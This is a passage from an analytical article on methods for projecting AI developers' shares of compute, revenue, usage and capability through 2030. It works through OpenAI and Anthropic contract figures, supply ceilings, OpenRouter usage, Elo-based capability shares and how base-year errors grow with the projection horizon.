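The projected share nearly halves between the top row and the bottom row, although neither company's plan changes. The middle row is also hard to defend, because if the industry built only half of what Patel expects, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably miss their targets too. The total and the company plans should come from the same date and, where possible, assume the same pace of construction.

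Even the bottom row isn't a share of compute. At the end of 2025 the two companies had 3.3 GW, which is 11 percent of 30 GW, but Epoch AI estimates that they had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating compute. The 30 GW probably includes cooling, chips not yet running, or both. The growth of the ratio is safer to use, because a mismatch in definitions cancels out if it stays the same. The ratio rises from 11 to 19.5 percent in two years, a factor of 1.78. Applying that factor to 15 to 20 percent of compute gives 27 to 36 percent at the end of 2027, a range that includes Dean's figure of 31 percent for the two companies together.

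A factor of 1.78 over two years is 1.33 a year, the same as the recent growth of OpenAI's share. So the companies' plans, compared with the newest supply estimates, imply that the trend will continue at about the same rate.

### What contracts are worth as evidence

By autumn 2026 the two companies had announced so many deals that adding them up would give a far larger number, but most of the announced capacity doesn't belong in a projection for 2027.

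Contracted capacity can take years to arrive. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). This appears to be the Ohio project that Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) lists at 8 GW of IT capacity, arriving in stages through 2032. OpenAI's Project Camellia in Georgia has a contract for 3.2 GW of electricity, but the first of it arrives in 2028, so it adds nothing to OpenAI's compute in 2027. GIC, an Anthropic investor, lists on its website Anthropic's agreements for up to 5 GW from Amazon and another 5 GW from Google and Broadcom. These also take several years to deliver, and Amazon's target for 2026 was only 1 GW.

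Dollar totals are a worse measure of compute shares than capacity totals, because they also depend on price and contract length. In September 2026, Parekh compared $517 billion of compute commitments by Anthropic with $750 billion by OpenAI, which would give Anthropic 41 percent of the pair's total. In October, the figure in Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing was $542 billion to $567 billion (Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An amended version in November listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, which would raise Anthropic's share to 55 percent if OpenAI's total were unchanged. The added obligations cannot have moved Anthropic's share of operating compute by 14 points in two months, since some of the payments run until 2045.

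The amounts due soon are more useful than the total. Of the $900.9 billion in commitments, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $22.4 billion. It has therefore committed to spending at roughly three times that rate, although part of the $70.7 billion is for things other than compute.

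Capital spending works well for projecting how many chips Google or Microsoft will own, but it is of almost no use for projecting the compute of a developer that rents. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At the $20,000 per H100e that Dean assumed for 2026, that would buy about 24,000 H100e. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

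A customer's commitment to pay doesn't guarantee that the supplier will deliver on time. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that gigawatt projects were running late and that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to fill the gap. A gigawatt would take 33 to 50 such sites. In November, after candidates who favoured restrictions on data centres won elections in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, OpenAI executives discussed reviewing their capacity expectations for 2027, though they had announced no change.

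Small delays matter because the plans require such fast growth. To go from 1.9 GW to 12 GW in two years, OpenAI has to multiply its capacity by 2.5 each year. If everything arrives three months late, it will have 9.5 GW at the end of 2027, and a six-month delay leaves 7.6 GW. But a delay that hits the whole industry equally also lowers the total and leaves shares about the same, so a share projection depends on whether one developer's sites are later than the others'.

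Deals announced by smaller developers need a larger discount. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, announced a partnership with Nvidia in March 2026 to deploy at least 1 GW. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a median forecast of 0.7 GW for all of the start-up's dedicated compute at the end of 2028, mainly because the start-up may not be able to finance the rest.

### Checking money against power

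When a developer has disclosed both a budget and a power target, an analyst can check one against the other. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At $2.00 per H100e-hour, that pays for an average of about 2.9 million H100e over the year.

If OpenAI's compute grew at a steady rate from 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, an average of 2.9 million in 2026 implies about 4.4 million at the end of that year, or 2.5 times its level a year earlier. Assuming a price of $1.50 an hour instead raises the average to 3.8 million and the year-end figure to 7.1 million, or 4.1 times the level a year earlier.

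Outside power forecasts narrow this estimate. They put OpenAI at 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, which would mean adding 3.1 to 4.1 GW during the year. If the additions are GB200s, at 1,210 H100e per megawatt, OpenAI would end the year with 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. The budget fits this forecast if OpenAI pays between $1.55 and $1.75 per H100e-hour. That seems plausible for a large customer on long contracts, since Epoch AI assumed $1.95 for Anthropic at the end of 2024 and newer chips give more compute per dollar. But Epoch AI also reports that rental prices rose about 30 percent in 2026, so the lower half of the power range seems safer.

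### Making the developers fit the total

After estimating each developer's compute, the analyst adds up the estimates and compares the sum with the world total. If the sum is too high, the analyst has usually counted some chips twice. For example, SpaceX has 3 GW and aims to add 10 GW in 2027. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* think it could just about reach that target. Adding those 13 GW to OpenAI's 12 and Anthropic's 9.5 gives 34.5 GW. But Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, so its 9.5 GW already includes some of SpaceX's capacity. A projection of compute use counts that shared capacity under Anthropic and only the rest of SpaceX's capacity under SpaceXAI.

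Lists of individual sites have the same problem when companies share a site. Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which it projects will reach 2.3 GW in May 2028. It lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Forecasters have to decide how to split the capacity of such sites, usually with little public evidence.

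Comparing the sum with the total can also show that two forecasts are incompatible. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, because he thinks they earn more from each chip than anyone else and can therefore outbid other buyers. He expects the industry to add 50 GW in 2027, and half of that would be 25 GW. The companies plan to add only about 11 GW between them that year, or 22 percent. His forecast conflicts with their plans unless he means the pace in the last few months of the year or expects them to buy much more than they had planned.

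Patel's larger claim, that the two companies will control most usable compute by the end of 2028, requires them to take more than half of new capacity. As with the share-of-growth method, if they start below half and take exactly half of everything new, they approach 50 percent but never reach it. New chips count for more, because Patel estimates that they deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. Even so, to pass 50 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2028, the companies would need 60 to 66 percent of the power added that year, a very large jump from 22 percent. This range assumes that they meet their plans for 2027, and that all the chips added in 2028, but none of the earlier ones, are of the new generation.

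If the sum is still too high after the analyst removes duplicates, it makes more sense to cut the least certain amounts first than to shrink every developer in proportion, which treats a target in a speech the same as a running data centre. The analyst would start with announced sites that lack power, then cut sites under construction, and cut operating capacity last. If the sum is too low, the rest goes to everyone else, and the analyst should ask whether other users would want that many chips.

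### A share found as a remainder

Europe 2031 projects regions instead of companies, and shows what can happen when one share is whatever the others leave over. Its forecasters expect the world's AI compute to grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 373 GW in 2031. They then estimate every region except the largest:

- Europe gets slightly over 5 percent, from a database of existing and announced data centres that adds up to almost 21 GW.
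- China gets about 15 percent, following forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project.
- The rest of the world outside the United States gets about 11 percent. Announcements in six countries, including 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, account for almost 24 GW of this.

The United States gets the remainder, a bit less than 70 percent. This number was calculated by subtraction, without counting American data centres, so it contains the errors in all the other shares.

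Announced projects are the most obvious source of error. Europe 2031 assumes that developers will complete most of the European ones, but acknowledges that some may never be built and that its database misses others. If only half of the capacity it projects for Europe and the rest of the world gets built, those regions lose about 31 GW. If chips are the bottleneck, the unused chips go elsewhere and the total stays at 373 GW. If they all go to the United States, its share rises from 68 to 77 percent. If buildings and power are the bottleneck, American capacity stays the same but the total falls to 342 GW, which raises the American share to about 75 percent.

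The share left for other places also depends on whose estimates are used for the United States and China. According to an earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast, the AI Futures Project gives China nearly the same share, approaching 16 percent by the end of the decade, but gives the United States 84 percent. That leaves practically nothing for Europe, the Gulf, India and everyone else. The 16-point difference in the US estimates therefore comes almost entirely from the share left for those other places. Out of 373 GW, it amounts to about 60 GW, twice the world's capacity at the start of 2026.

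The same thing happens when an analyst estimates the five developers and labels the rest "other". An analyst who also estimates the largest group directly, even roughly, can check the remainder against that estimate.

### The supply ceiling

Suppose the leading developers together hold a share s of the world's compute, the world's compute grows by a factor G this year, and the leaders can never hold more than a share c. Then their compute can grow by at most

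G × c ÷ s

With G = 3 and c = 80 percent, leaders with 20 percent of the world's compute could in principle grow twelvefold in a year. The maximum is sixfold at 40 percent, fourfold at 60 percent, and threefold at 80 percent, the same as the world's total compute. This limit therefore allows fourfold annual growth only while the leaders hold 60 percent or less.

In practice the limit will be felt earlier, because other users don't give up their existing chips all at once and the leaders have to grow mainly from new ones. To grow by a factor g, they need this fraction of the year's new chips:

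s × (g − 1) ÷ (G − 1)

In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20 percent would take 30 percent of new chips in the first year and 95 percent in the fifth. Long before the fifth year, they would be bidding against Google, Meta and every other cloud customer for the same chips. In Dean's forecast, the five leading American developers hold 62 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2027 (counting xAI at 9 percent), so their combined share could grow after that by a factor of at most 1.6.

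Production itself might also slow down. Europe 2031 expects growth in the world's AI power capacity to slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It assumes about 700 of them in 2031, enough to make chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. The forecast needs about two-fifths of that. (Growth in H100e would be somewhat faster than growth in gigawatts, because chips also become more efficient.)

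Epoch AI thinks capital could be the limit instead. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and was taking up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Their spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year, and chips give about 30 percent more compute per dollar each year. Together, these let the companies buy about 2.2 times as much compute each year (1.7 × 1.3), at the low end of Epoch AI's range of two to three times.

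Keeping the leaders at four times a year without any further gain in share would take much more. On a strict calculation, purchases of compute have to quadruple every year, so spending has to rise by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1 times, well above the doubling that Epoch AI gives as a minimum. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending in 2030 would be:

| Growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | Total, 2027 to 2030 |
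|---|---|---|
| 1.7× a year (recent rate) | $4.9 trillion | $10.5 trillion |
| 2× a year | $8 trillion | $15 trillion |
| 3.1× a year | about $29 trillion | about $43 trillion |

The first row is close to the total of more than $10 trillion that Patel and his interviewer expect by the end of the decade. Even at that scale, they discuss whether the borrowing could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries. The last row would require more than a quarter of today's world output in a single year.

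Faster economic growth could raise the ceiling most, since it would provide both the money and a reason to spend it. Epoch AI considers such growth necessary for spending on that scale. Chip designers could also improve price-performance faster than 30 percent a year, perhaps with AI's help. Chipmakers could switch EUV machines from making phone and laptop chips to making AI chips, which would at most roughly double Europe 2031's total. Outbidding other users raises the leaders' share, but it raises the ceiling only if higher prices persuade suppliers to build more factories, which takes years.

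Construction times may slow the leading developers before they run out of chips to take over. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend alone would imply.

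OpenAI and Anthropic can both gain share every year while the leading developers are still taking chips from the rest of the world. Once the leaders reach the ceiling, either company can grow faster than the industry only if another leading developer grows more slowly than the industry.

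## Projecting shares of revenue, usage and capability

Chip supply limits how fast a developer's share of compute can rise. Revenue has no such limit, and shares of it have moved much faster. Anthropic's share of the compute used by it and OpenAI rose from 35 to 41 percent during 2025. Its share of their combined revenue rose from 29 to 63 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

### Two companies' revenue over one year

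Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to its stock-market prospectus, cited in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI is still private, but it told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that this was nearly three times as much as a year earlier, which implies revenue of about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

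Anthropic's share of the pair's revenue therefore rose from 29 percent (1.4 ÷ 4.8) to 63 percent (17 ÷ 27). If it continued in a straight line, the share would rise another 34 points to 97 percent in the third quarter of 2027 and pass 100 percent one quarter later.

Extrapolating the log-odds gives a lower figure. Anthropic's revenue was 0.41 times OpenAI's in the first of the two quarters and 1.7 times in the second, so the odds rose by a factor of 4.13. Another year at that rate would raise them to 7.0, a share of 88 percent. That is at least possible, but it requires Anthropic's revenue to multiply by 12 again while OpenAI's triples. Anthropic would then take in $206 billion in one quarter, or over $800 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole industry was spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

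The quarterly figures give a better idea of what happened:

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $3.4 billion | 29% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $5.7 billion | 46% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% |

The first-quarter amounts are calculated backwards from the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent and OpenAI's by 18 percent. Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the first time that quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

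All of Anthropic's gain in share came before the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter its growth slowed to 47 percent while OpenAI's rose to 49 percent, and Anthropic's share fell by a fraction of a point. The factor of 12 that both projections rely on is an average of very different rates. Four quarters of 144 percent growth would multiply revenue by 35, while four quarters at 47 percent would multiply it by 4.7. By the third quarter, Anthropic was growing more slowly than the average. If both companies kept growing at their third-quarter rates, Anthropic's share would be about 61 percent a year later.

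The latest quarter may also be a poor guide. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20 percent below the company's own expectations. Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is the revenue of a short period scaled up to twelve months.

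If OpenAI's run rate stayed flat at $50 billion a year, it would report $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, 25 percent more than for the third, because its revenue rose during the third quarter and ended it well above the quarter's average. Anthropic's share would rise to 67 percent if its revenue grew by 47 percent again, to $25 billion, but would stay at 63 percent if its revenue grew by only 25 percent.

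Mixing run rates with quarterly revenue can cause large errors when companies grow this fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter of 2026. Its revenue for the quarter was about $4.8 billion, or $19 billion a year, so using the final run rate would overstate the quarter's revenue by more than half. Companies also calculate run rates in different ways. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) says that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of what customers will spend on usage. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation. Quarterly revenue is the safer choice where both companies have reported it.

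### Sales through partners

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October the reported figure fell to $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost any customers. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the difference to how sales through partners are counted. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Anthropic's models, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own portion of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to give OpenAI's investors the comparison with Anthropic that they wanted.

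An analyst can put the two companies on the same basis in either direction.

1. Raise OpenAI's revenue. If the ratio of 70 to 50 held for the whole third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion becomes $14 billion, and Anthropic's share falls from 63 to 55 percent.
2. Lower Anthropic's revenue. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article based on a Reuters report about the prospectus. Those fees were 7.6 percent of Anthropic's total revenue. Taking the same percentage off $17 billion leaves $15.7 billion, and a share of 61 percent.

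The results differ because partners take a much larger share of what customers spend on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. The $20 billion adjustment is 29 percent of the $70 billion total. The 55 percent figure is the better estimate of which company's models customers pay for. The 61 percent figure is closer to how the money that reaches the two companies is split, but it overstates Anthropic's position because Anthropic has to pay for the chips behind its cloud sales out of that money.

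OpenAI has told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require it to record the full amount, because it sets the prices and is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI's claim is too strong for 2025, when the fees came to only about $351 million. But at Anthropic's pace in the second quarter of 2026, the same percentage would come to about $3.5 billion a year.

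A constant difference in accounting distorts a projected trend less than it distorts a starting share. If OpenAI's revenue needs to be multiplied by 1.4 in both years, the odds still rise by a factor of 4.13, and the log-odds projection for 2027 falls only from 88 to 83 percent. The difference probably has not stayed constant, though. OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft in April 2026, and the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon and Google rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025.

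A few customers can also shift these shares. Two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and most of its large customers have no long-term contract. If a customer that provided 12 percent of its revenue had switched to OpenAI before the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue would have been 55 percent instead of 63. An analyst could not predict such a switch from past revenue trends.

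A lead in revenue does not mean an equal lead in money to spend on compute. OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, by Forlini's account, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Anthropic therefore had 53 percent of the two companies' combined funds, compared with 63 percent of their combined revenue. A company can use investors' money to keep buying chips for some time after its sales slow.

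### Usage on a routing platform

Revenue depends on prices as well as usage. Anthropic says that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in the same period. If a developer halves its price and its usage rises by 50 percent, its revenue falls by a quarter.

Few developers publish how much people use their models, so researchers turn to platforms that handle requests for many developers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses OpenRouter, which lets programmers send requests to different companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19 percent of usage on OpenRouter, and no other reached 16 percent.

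Akimitsu summarises these shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares, multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of market shares, one company with the whole market scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Usage on OpenRouter scores 1,149, the same as a market of about 8.7 equal providers. This score is a lower bound, because Akimitsu does not square the combined share of the smallest providers, which treats each of them as having a share near zero. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

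The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, like the shares it is calculated from, depends on the denominator. The five developers' shares of their combined compute at the end of 2025 give an index of about 2,200, which looks highly concentrated because any group of five measured this way scores at least 2,000. If the denominator is all the world's operating compute, the same five developers contribute only about 325 points. A projected index also doesn't show which developer holds which share, so two developers could swap places without changing it.

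OpenRouter's users are not typical. Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) accounted for about 66 percent of its activity, and American developers' models for 33 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic together therefore had at most a third of usage there in the same quarter that they took in $27 billion. Akimitsu warns that the platform does not cover all model use. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or another developer's app, companies that buy directly from a developer, and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. It also leaves out customers who buy through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and those customers provided almost half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

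A routing service presumably appeals most to programmers who want to compare prices and switch easily, which favours cheap models. Shares of usage can therefore differ greatly from shares of revenue. Suppose Chinese models have 66 percent of usage and American models 33 percent, but American models cost five times as much for the same usage. The Chinese developers then earn 66 dollars for every 165 that the Americans earn, or 29 percent of the revenue.

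OpenRouter is more useful for spotting changes, because customers who can switch in an afternoon will probably react to a new model before a bank with a yearly contract does. Forlini reports that in early December 2026, OpenRouter's data suggested Google was gaining share after it released its Neon model. An analyst could treat that as a reason to recheck the revenue trend, but it would be a mistake to add the percentage-point change on OpenRouter to Google's share of the whole market.

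### Why capability has no total

A developer cannot have a share of total capability, because developers' capabilities do not add up to a total the way their compute does. Two data centres with a million H100e each have two million between them, but two models that each answer 60 percent of a test's questions correctly do not make one that answers 120 percent.

One can divide a model's test score by the sum of all the models' scores, but the resulting share depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60. Their shares of the total score are 57 and 43 percent. If the test's designers add 100 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the scores become 180 and 160 and the shares become 53 and 47 percent, even though neither model has changed.

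Analysts who need to project relative capability have several substitutes, and each suits a different kind of question.

A developer's lag can be measured as the number of months since the leader first reached the score of the developer's best model. Sebastian Raschka did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

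Lags are easy to interpret, and they are usually what people want to know when they ask how long a lead will last. But they don't sum to a fixed total as shares do, and they vary by field. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Lags also change in jumps, since a developer that releases a model every four months can look four months further behind just before a release than just after the previous one.

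**Head-to-head win rates.** Some rankings show people two models' answers to the same request and ask which is better. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns the results into ratings. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected win rate is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If one model leads another by 20 points, they split their contests 53 to 47. These are shares of contests won, and they don't measure how much more useful the better model is. Voters also may not be able to judge answers to hard questions.

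Elo ratings are log-odds on a different scale, where about 174 points equal one unit of log-odds. A straight-line projection of ratings therefore behaves like the log-odds projections for compute. Each developer's share is its weight, 10^(rating/400), divided by the sum of all developers' weights. With ratings of 1,500, 1,480 and 1,400, the shares are 41, 36 and 23 percent.

This formula is an attraction model, and it gives a developer a larger share for entering duplicate models. If the developer rated 1,400 enters a second model as good as its first, its combined share rises from 23 to 37 percent, and the developer moves from last place to first. The analyst should count one model per developer.

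**Share of leading models released.** Akimitsu reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Epoch AI's data for 2025, or 48 percent, and American organisations released 68, or 41 percent. Such shares add to 100 percent across all countries and are easy to project. They help show how many organisations or countries can build models near the frontier, but not who is ahead, because the year's best model counts the same as the hundredth best and a developer can raise its share by releasing more versions.

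Measured concentration depends heavily on whether shares are calculated by developer or by country. By developer, the concentration index was about 490 in 2025, which is what roughly 20 organisations with equal shares would produce. By country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. But the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July, so a single model accounts for more than 4 percentage points of share, and Akimitsu calls the figure provisional.

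Barring ties, only one developer can be first at a time, so the developers' probabilities of being first on a given future date add to 100 percent. If the analyst expects one developer to lead another by m points, and the lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the probability that it is ahead is Φ(m ÷ σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For example, an expected lead of 20 points with a standard deviation of 40 gives 69 percent. With three or more developers, it is easier to simulate many possible futures and count how often each developer comes first, as forecasters also do for compute.

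The probability that a developer will lead is the right quantity for someone who cares which company will have the best model in 2028, but it reflects the forecaster's uncertainty as much as the developers' abilities. It can fall from 84 to 58 percent if σ, the standard deviation of the forecast lead, rises from 20 to 100, even when the expected lead stays the same.

The next table applies these scales to the same two developers, one rated 1,500 and the other 20 or 100 points lower. It assumes that the leader's rating has been rising by 100 points a year, and that the lead in a year's time has an expected value equal to today's lead and a standard deviation of 40 points.

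| Scale | 20-point lead | 100-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's rating as a share of both ratings | 50.3% | 51.7% |
| Leader's share of head-to-head wins | 53% | 64% |
| Leader's probability of being ahead in a year | 69% | 99% |
| Leader's share of first places today | 100% | 100% |
| Follower's lag | 2.4 months | 12 months |

The leader of a close race can therefore have a "capability share" of 50, 53, 69 or 100 percent. The 50 percent figure is meaningless, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary and adding 1,000 to both ratings would change it. The others are legitimate, but no one can check a forecast that gives a percentage without naming the scale. Small changes also look very different on each scale. If the follower gains 40 Elo points and goes from 20 behind to 20 ahead, the original leader's share of wins falls by 6 percentage points, while its share of first places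 goes from 100 percent to zero.

### How far compute predicts capability

Many people project compute to predict who will have the best models. This would work well if the developer with the most compute reliably had the most capable models, but the evidence for that is mixed.

There are good reasons to expect compute and capability to be connected. Epoch AI calls the scaling of compute the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier. It also notes that OpenAI's compute has grown roughly fourfold a year, while the compute used for the largest training runs has grown at a similar rate of four- to fivefold a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025.

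Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, which makes any trend based on their estimates less reliable.

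A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small relative to a leading developer's fleet. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, the run would take about 2.9 million chip-days. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so its whole fleet could finish the run in under three days. In practice, Anthropic could not use the whole fleet at once, because the chips are of several kinds and in many places. But the calculation suggests that most of a developer's compute goes to other things, such as experiments and serving customers, so a larger share of compute does not necessarily mean larger training runs.

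Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a developer with twice the compute can run twice as many, or test ideas at a larger scale. On this view, compute contributes through research, and its effect is slower and less certain than that of training a bigger model.

How long an advantage in compute lasts depends on how quickly methods spread between developers. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. A developer whose methods are about seven and a half months ahead can then match a rival with twice its compute. If everyone learns new methods within weeks, the developer with more compute keeps its advantage. If each developer can keep its methods secret for a year, the quality of its research could easily matter more than its share of chips.

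Open-weight models are the strongest evidence against a tight link between compute and capability. China had about 5 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, or around 1 million H100e, which is less than OpenAI alone used. Moonshot had only some of those chips, yet by December 2026 its best model was three months behind the best public closed models. The compute gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because they leave out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Following is also easier than leading, because a follower can use published research and learn from the leader's models. Moonshot's success shows that a developer can stay close behind the leaders with much less compute than they have, but overtaking them may take more.

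Among the five developers in the running example, more compute doesn't always go with more capable models either. Epoch AI describes the five as probably the most compute-rich in the world but not necessarily the leaders in model quality. In May 2026 it judged that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding (writing software over many steps with little supervision), although DeepMind used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Meta's lab had 84 percent as much compute as Anthropic, and Epoch AI described Meta as still spending heavily to catch up.

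Revenue gives a similar picture, to the extent that customers pay more for better models. Anthropic had 41 percent of its and OpenAI's combined compute at the end of 2025, but 46 percent of their combined revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 63 percent in the second. An analyst who projected revenue from compute shares would have missed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI.

When compute and capability are correlated, some of the correlation arises because developers with good models earn revenue that they spend on compute. An analyst who attributes all of it to compute's effect on capability will overestimate the capability of a developer that gets its chips another way, for example from a rich parent company.

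Compute shares therefore seem more useful for judging which developers can stay near the frontier than for picking the leader among them. Converting the shares into months helps with this, because a large gap in share can mean a lag of only months. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025. At that rate, DeepMind's compute at the end of the year was less than one month behind OpenAI's, Anthropic's was three months behind, Meta's four and a half, and SpaceXAI's a little over eight. SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute, a level OpenAI had reached that spring.

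Converting shares into time also makes the 2030 projections less dramatic. In the separate-growth projection, Anthropic has 56 percent of the five developers' compute and OpenAI has 26 percent, a ratio of almost 2.2 to 1. With Anthropic's compute growing 5.7-fold a year, OpenAI is only about five months behind. If growth had slowed to a doubling every year by then, OpenAI would be 13 months behind with the same shares.

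## Testing how far the base year and the assumed trend move the result

The separate-growth method gives Anthropic 56 percent of the five developers' compute in 2030. That figure depends on an estimate that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 145,000 to 298,000 for that estimate. With every other number unchanged, Anthropic's share in 2030 is 89 percent at the bottom of the interval and 18 percent at the top, which is slightly less than its share in 2025.

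### How errors grow with the horizon

For the shift-share method, an analyst can work out the effect of an error before running any projection. The method adds x/y times the past change in share to the launch share, where x is the horizon and y the base period. Collecting the terms gives

s(target) = (1 + x/y) × s(launch) − (x/y) × s(base)

With one year of data and a five-year horizon, x/y is 5. An error of one percentage point in the launch share moves the projected share six points, and the same error in the base share moves it five points in the opposite direction.

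| Horizon | Base period | An error in the launch share counts | An error in the base share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 6 times | 5 times |
| 5 years | 2 years | 3.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 4 years | 2 years | 3 times | 2 times |
| 5 years | 5 years | 2 times | once |

The last row follows a common recommendation, which Rayer cites, to make the base period as long as the horizon. AI developers rarely have enough history for that. Projecting to 2030 this way would require shares for 2020, but xAI was founded in 2023.

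Because the two terms have opposite signs, errors that affect both years tend to cancel. If a definition makes a developer's share two points too high in both years, the projection is also two points too high, whatever the horizon. If the definition changes between the two years, the projection could be 10 or 12 points off. An analyst should usually prefer a consistent definition to a slightly better one.

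The same multipliers apply to separate growth, but as exponents:

p(target) = p(launch)^(1 + x/y) ÷ p(base)^(x/y)

Overestimating a developer's launch-year compute by 10 percent multiplies its projected 2030 compute by 1.1⁶, or 1.77. The upper end of Anthropic's interval for 2024 is about 2.06 times the lower end, and this gap grows to a factor of roughly 37 (2.06⁵) in the 2030 projection, which ranges from 1.2 billion to 44 billion H100e.

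To see what this does to a share, let r be the yearly change in a developer's log-odds. If r changes by a small amount Δr, the projected share s moves by approximately

Δs ≈ s × (1 − s) × x × Δr

The product s × (1 − s) is largest when s is 50 percent, so mid-sized shares are the most sensitive. Doubling a developer's odds raises a 50 percent share to 67 percent but a 2 percent share to only about 4 percent, and a developer with 98 percent can gain at most 2 points.

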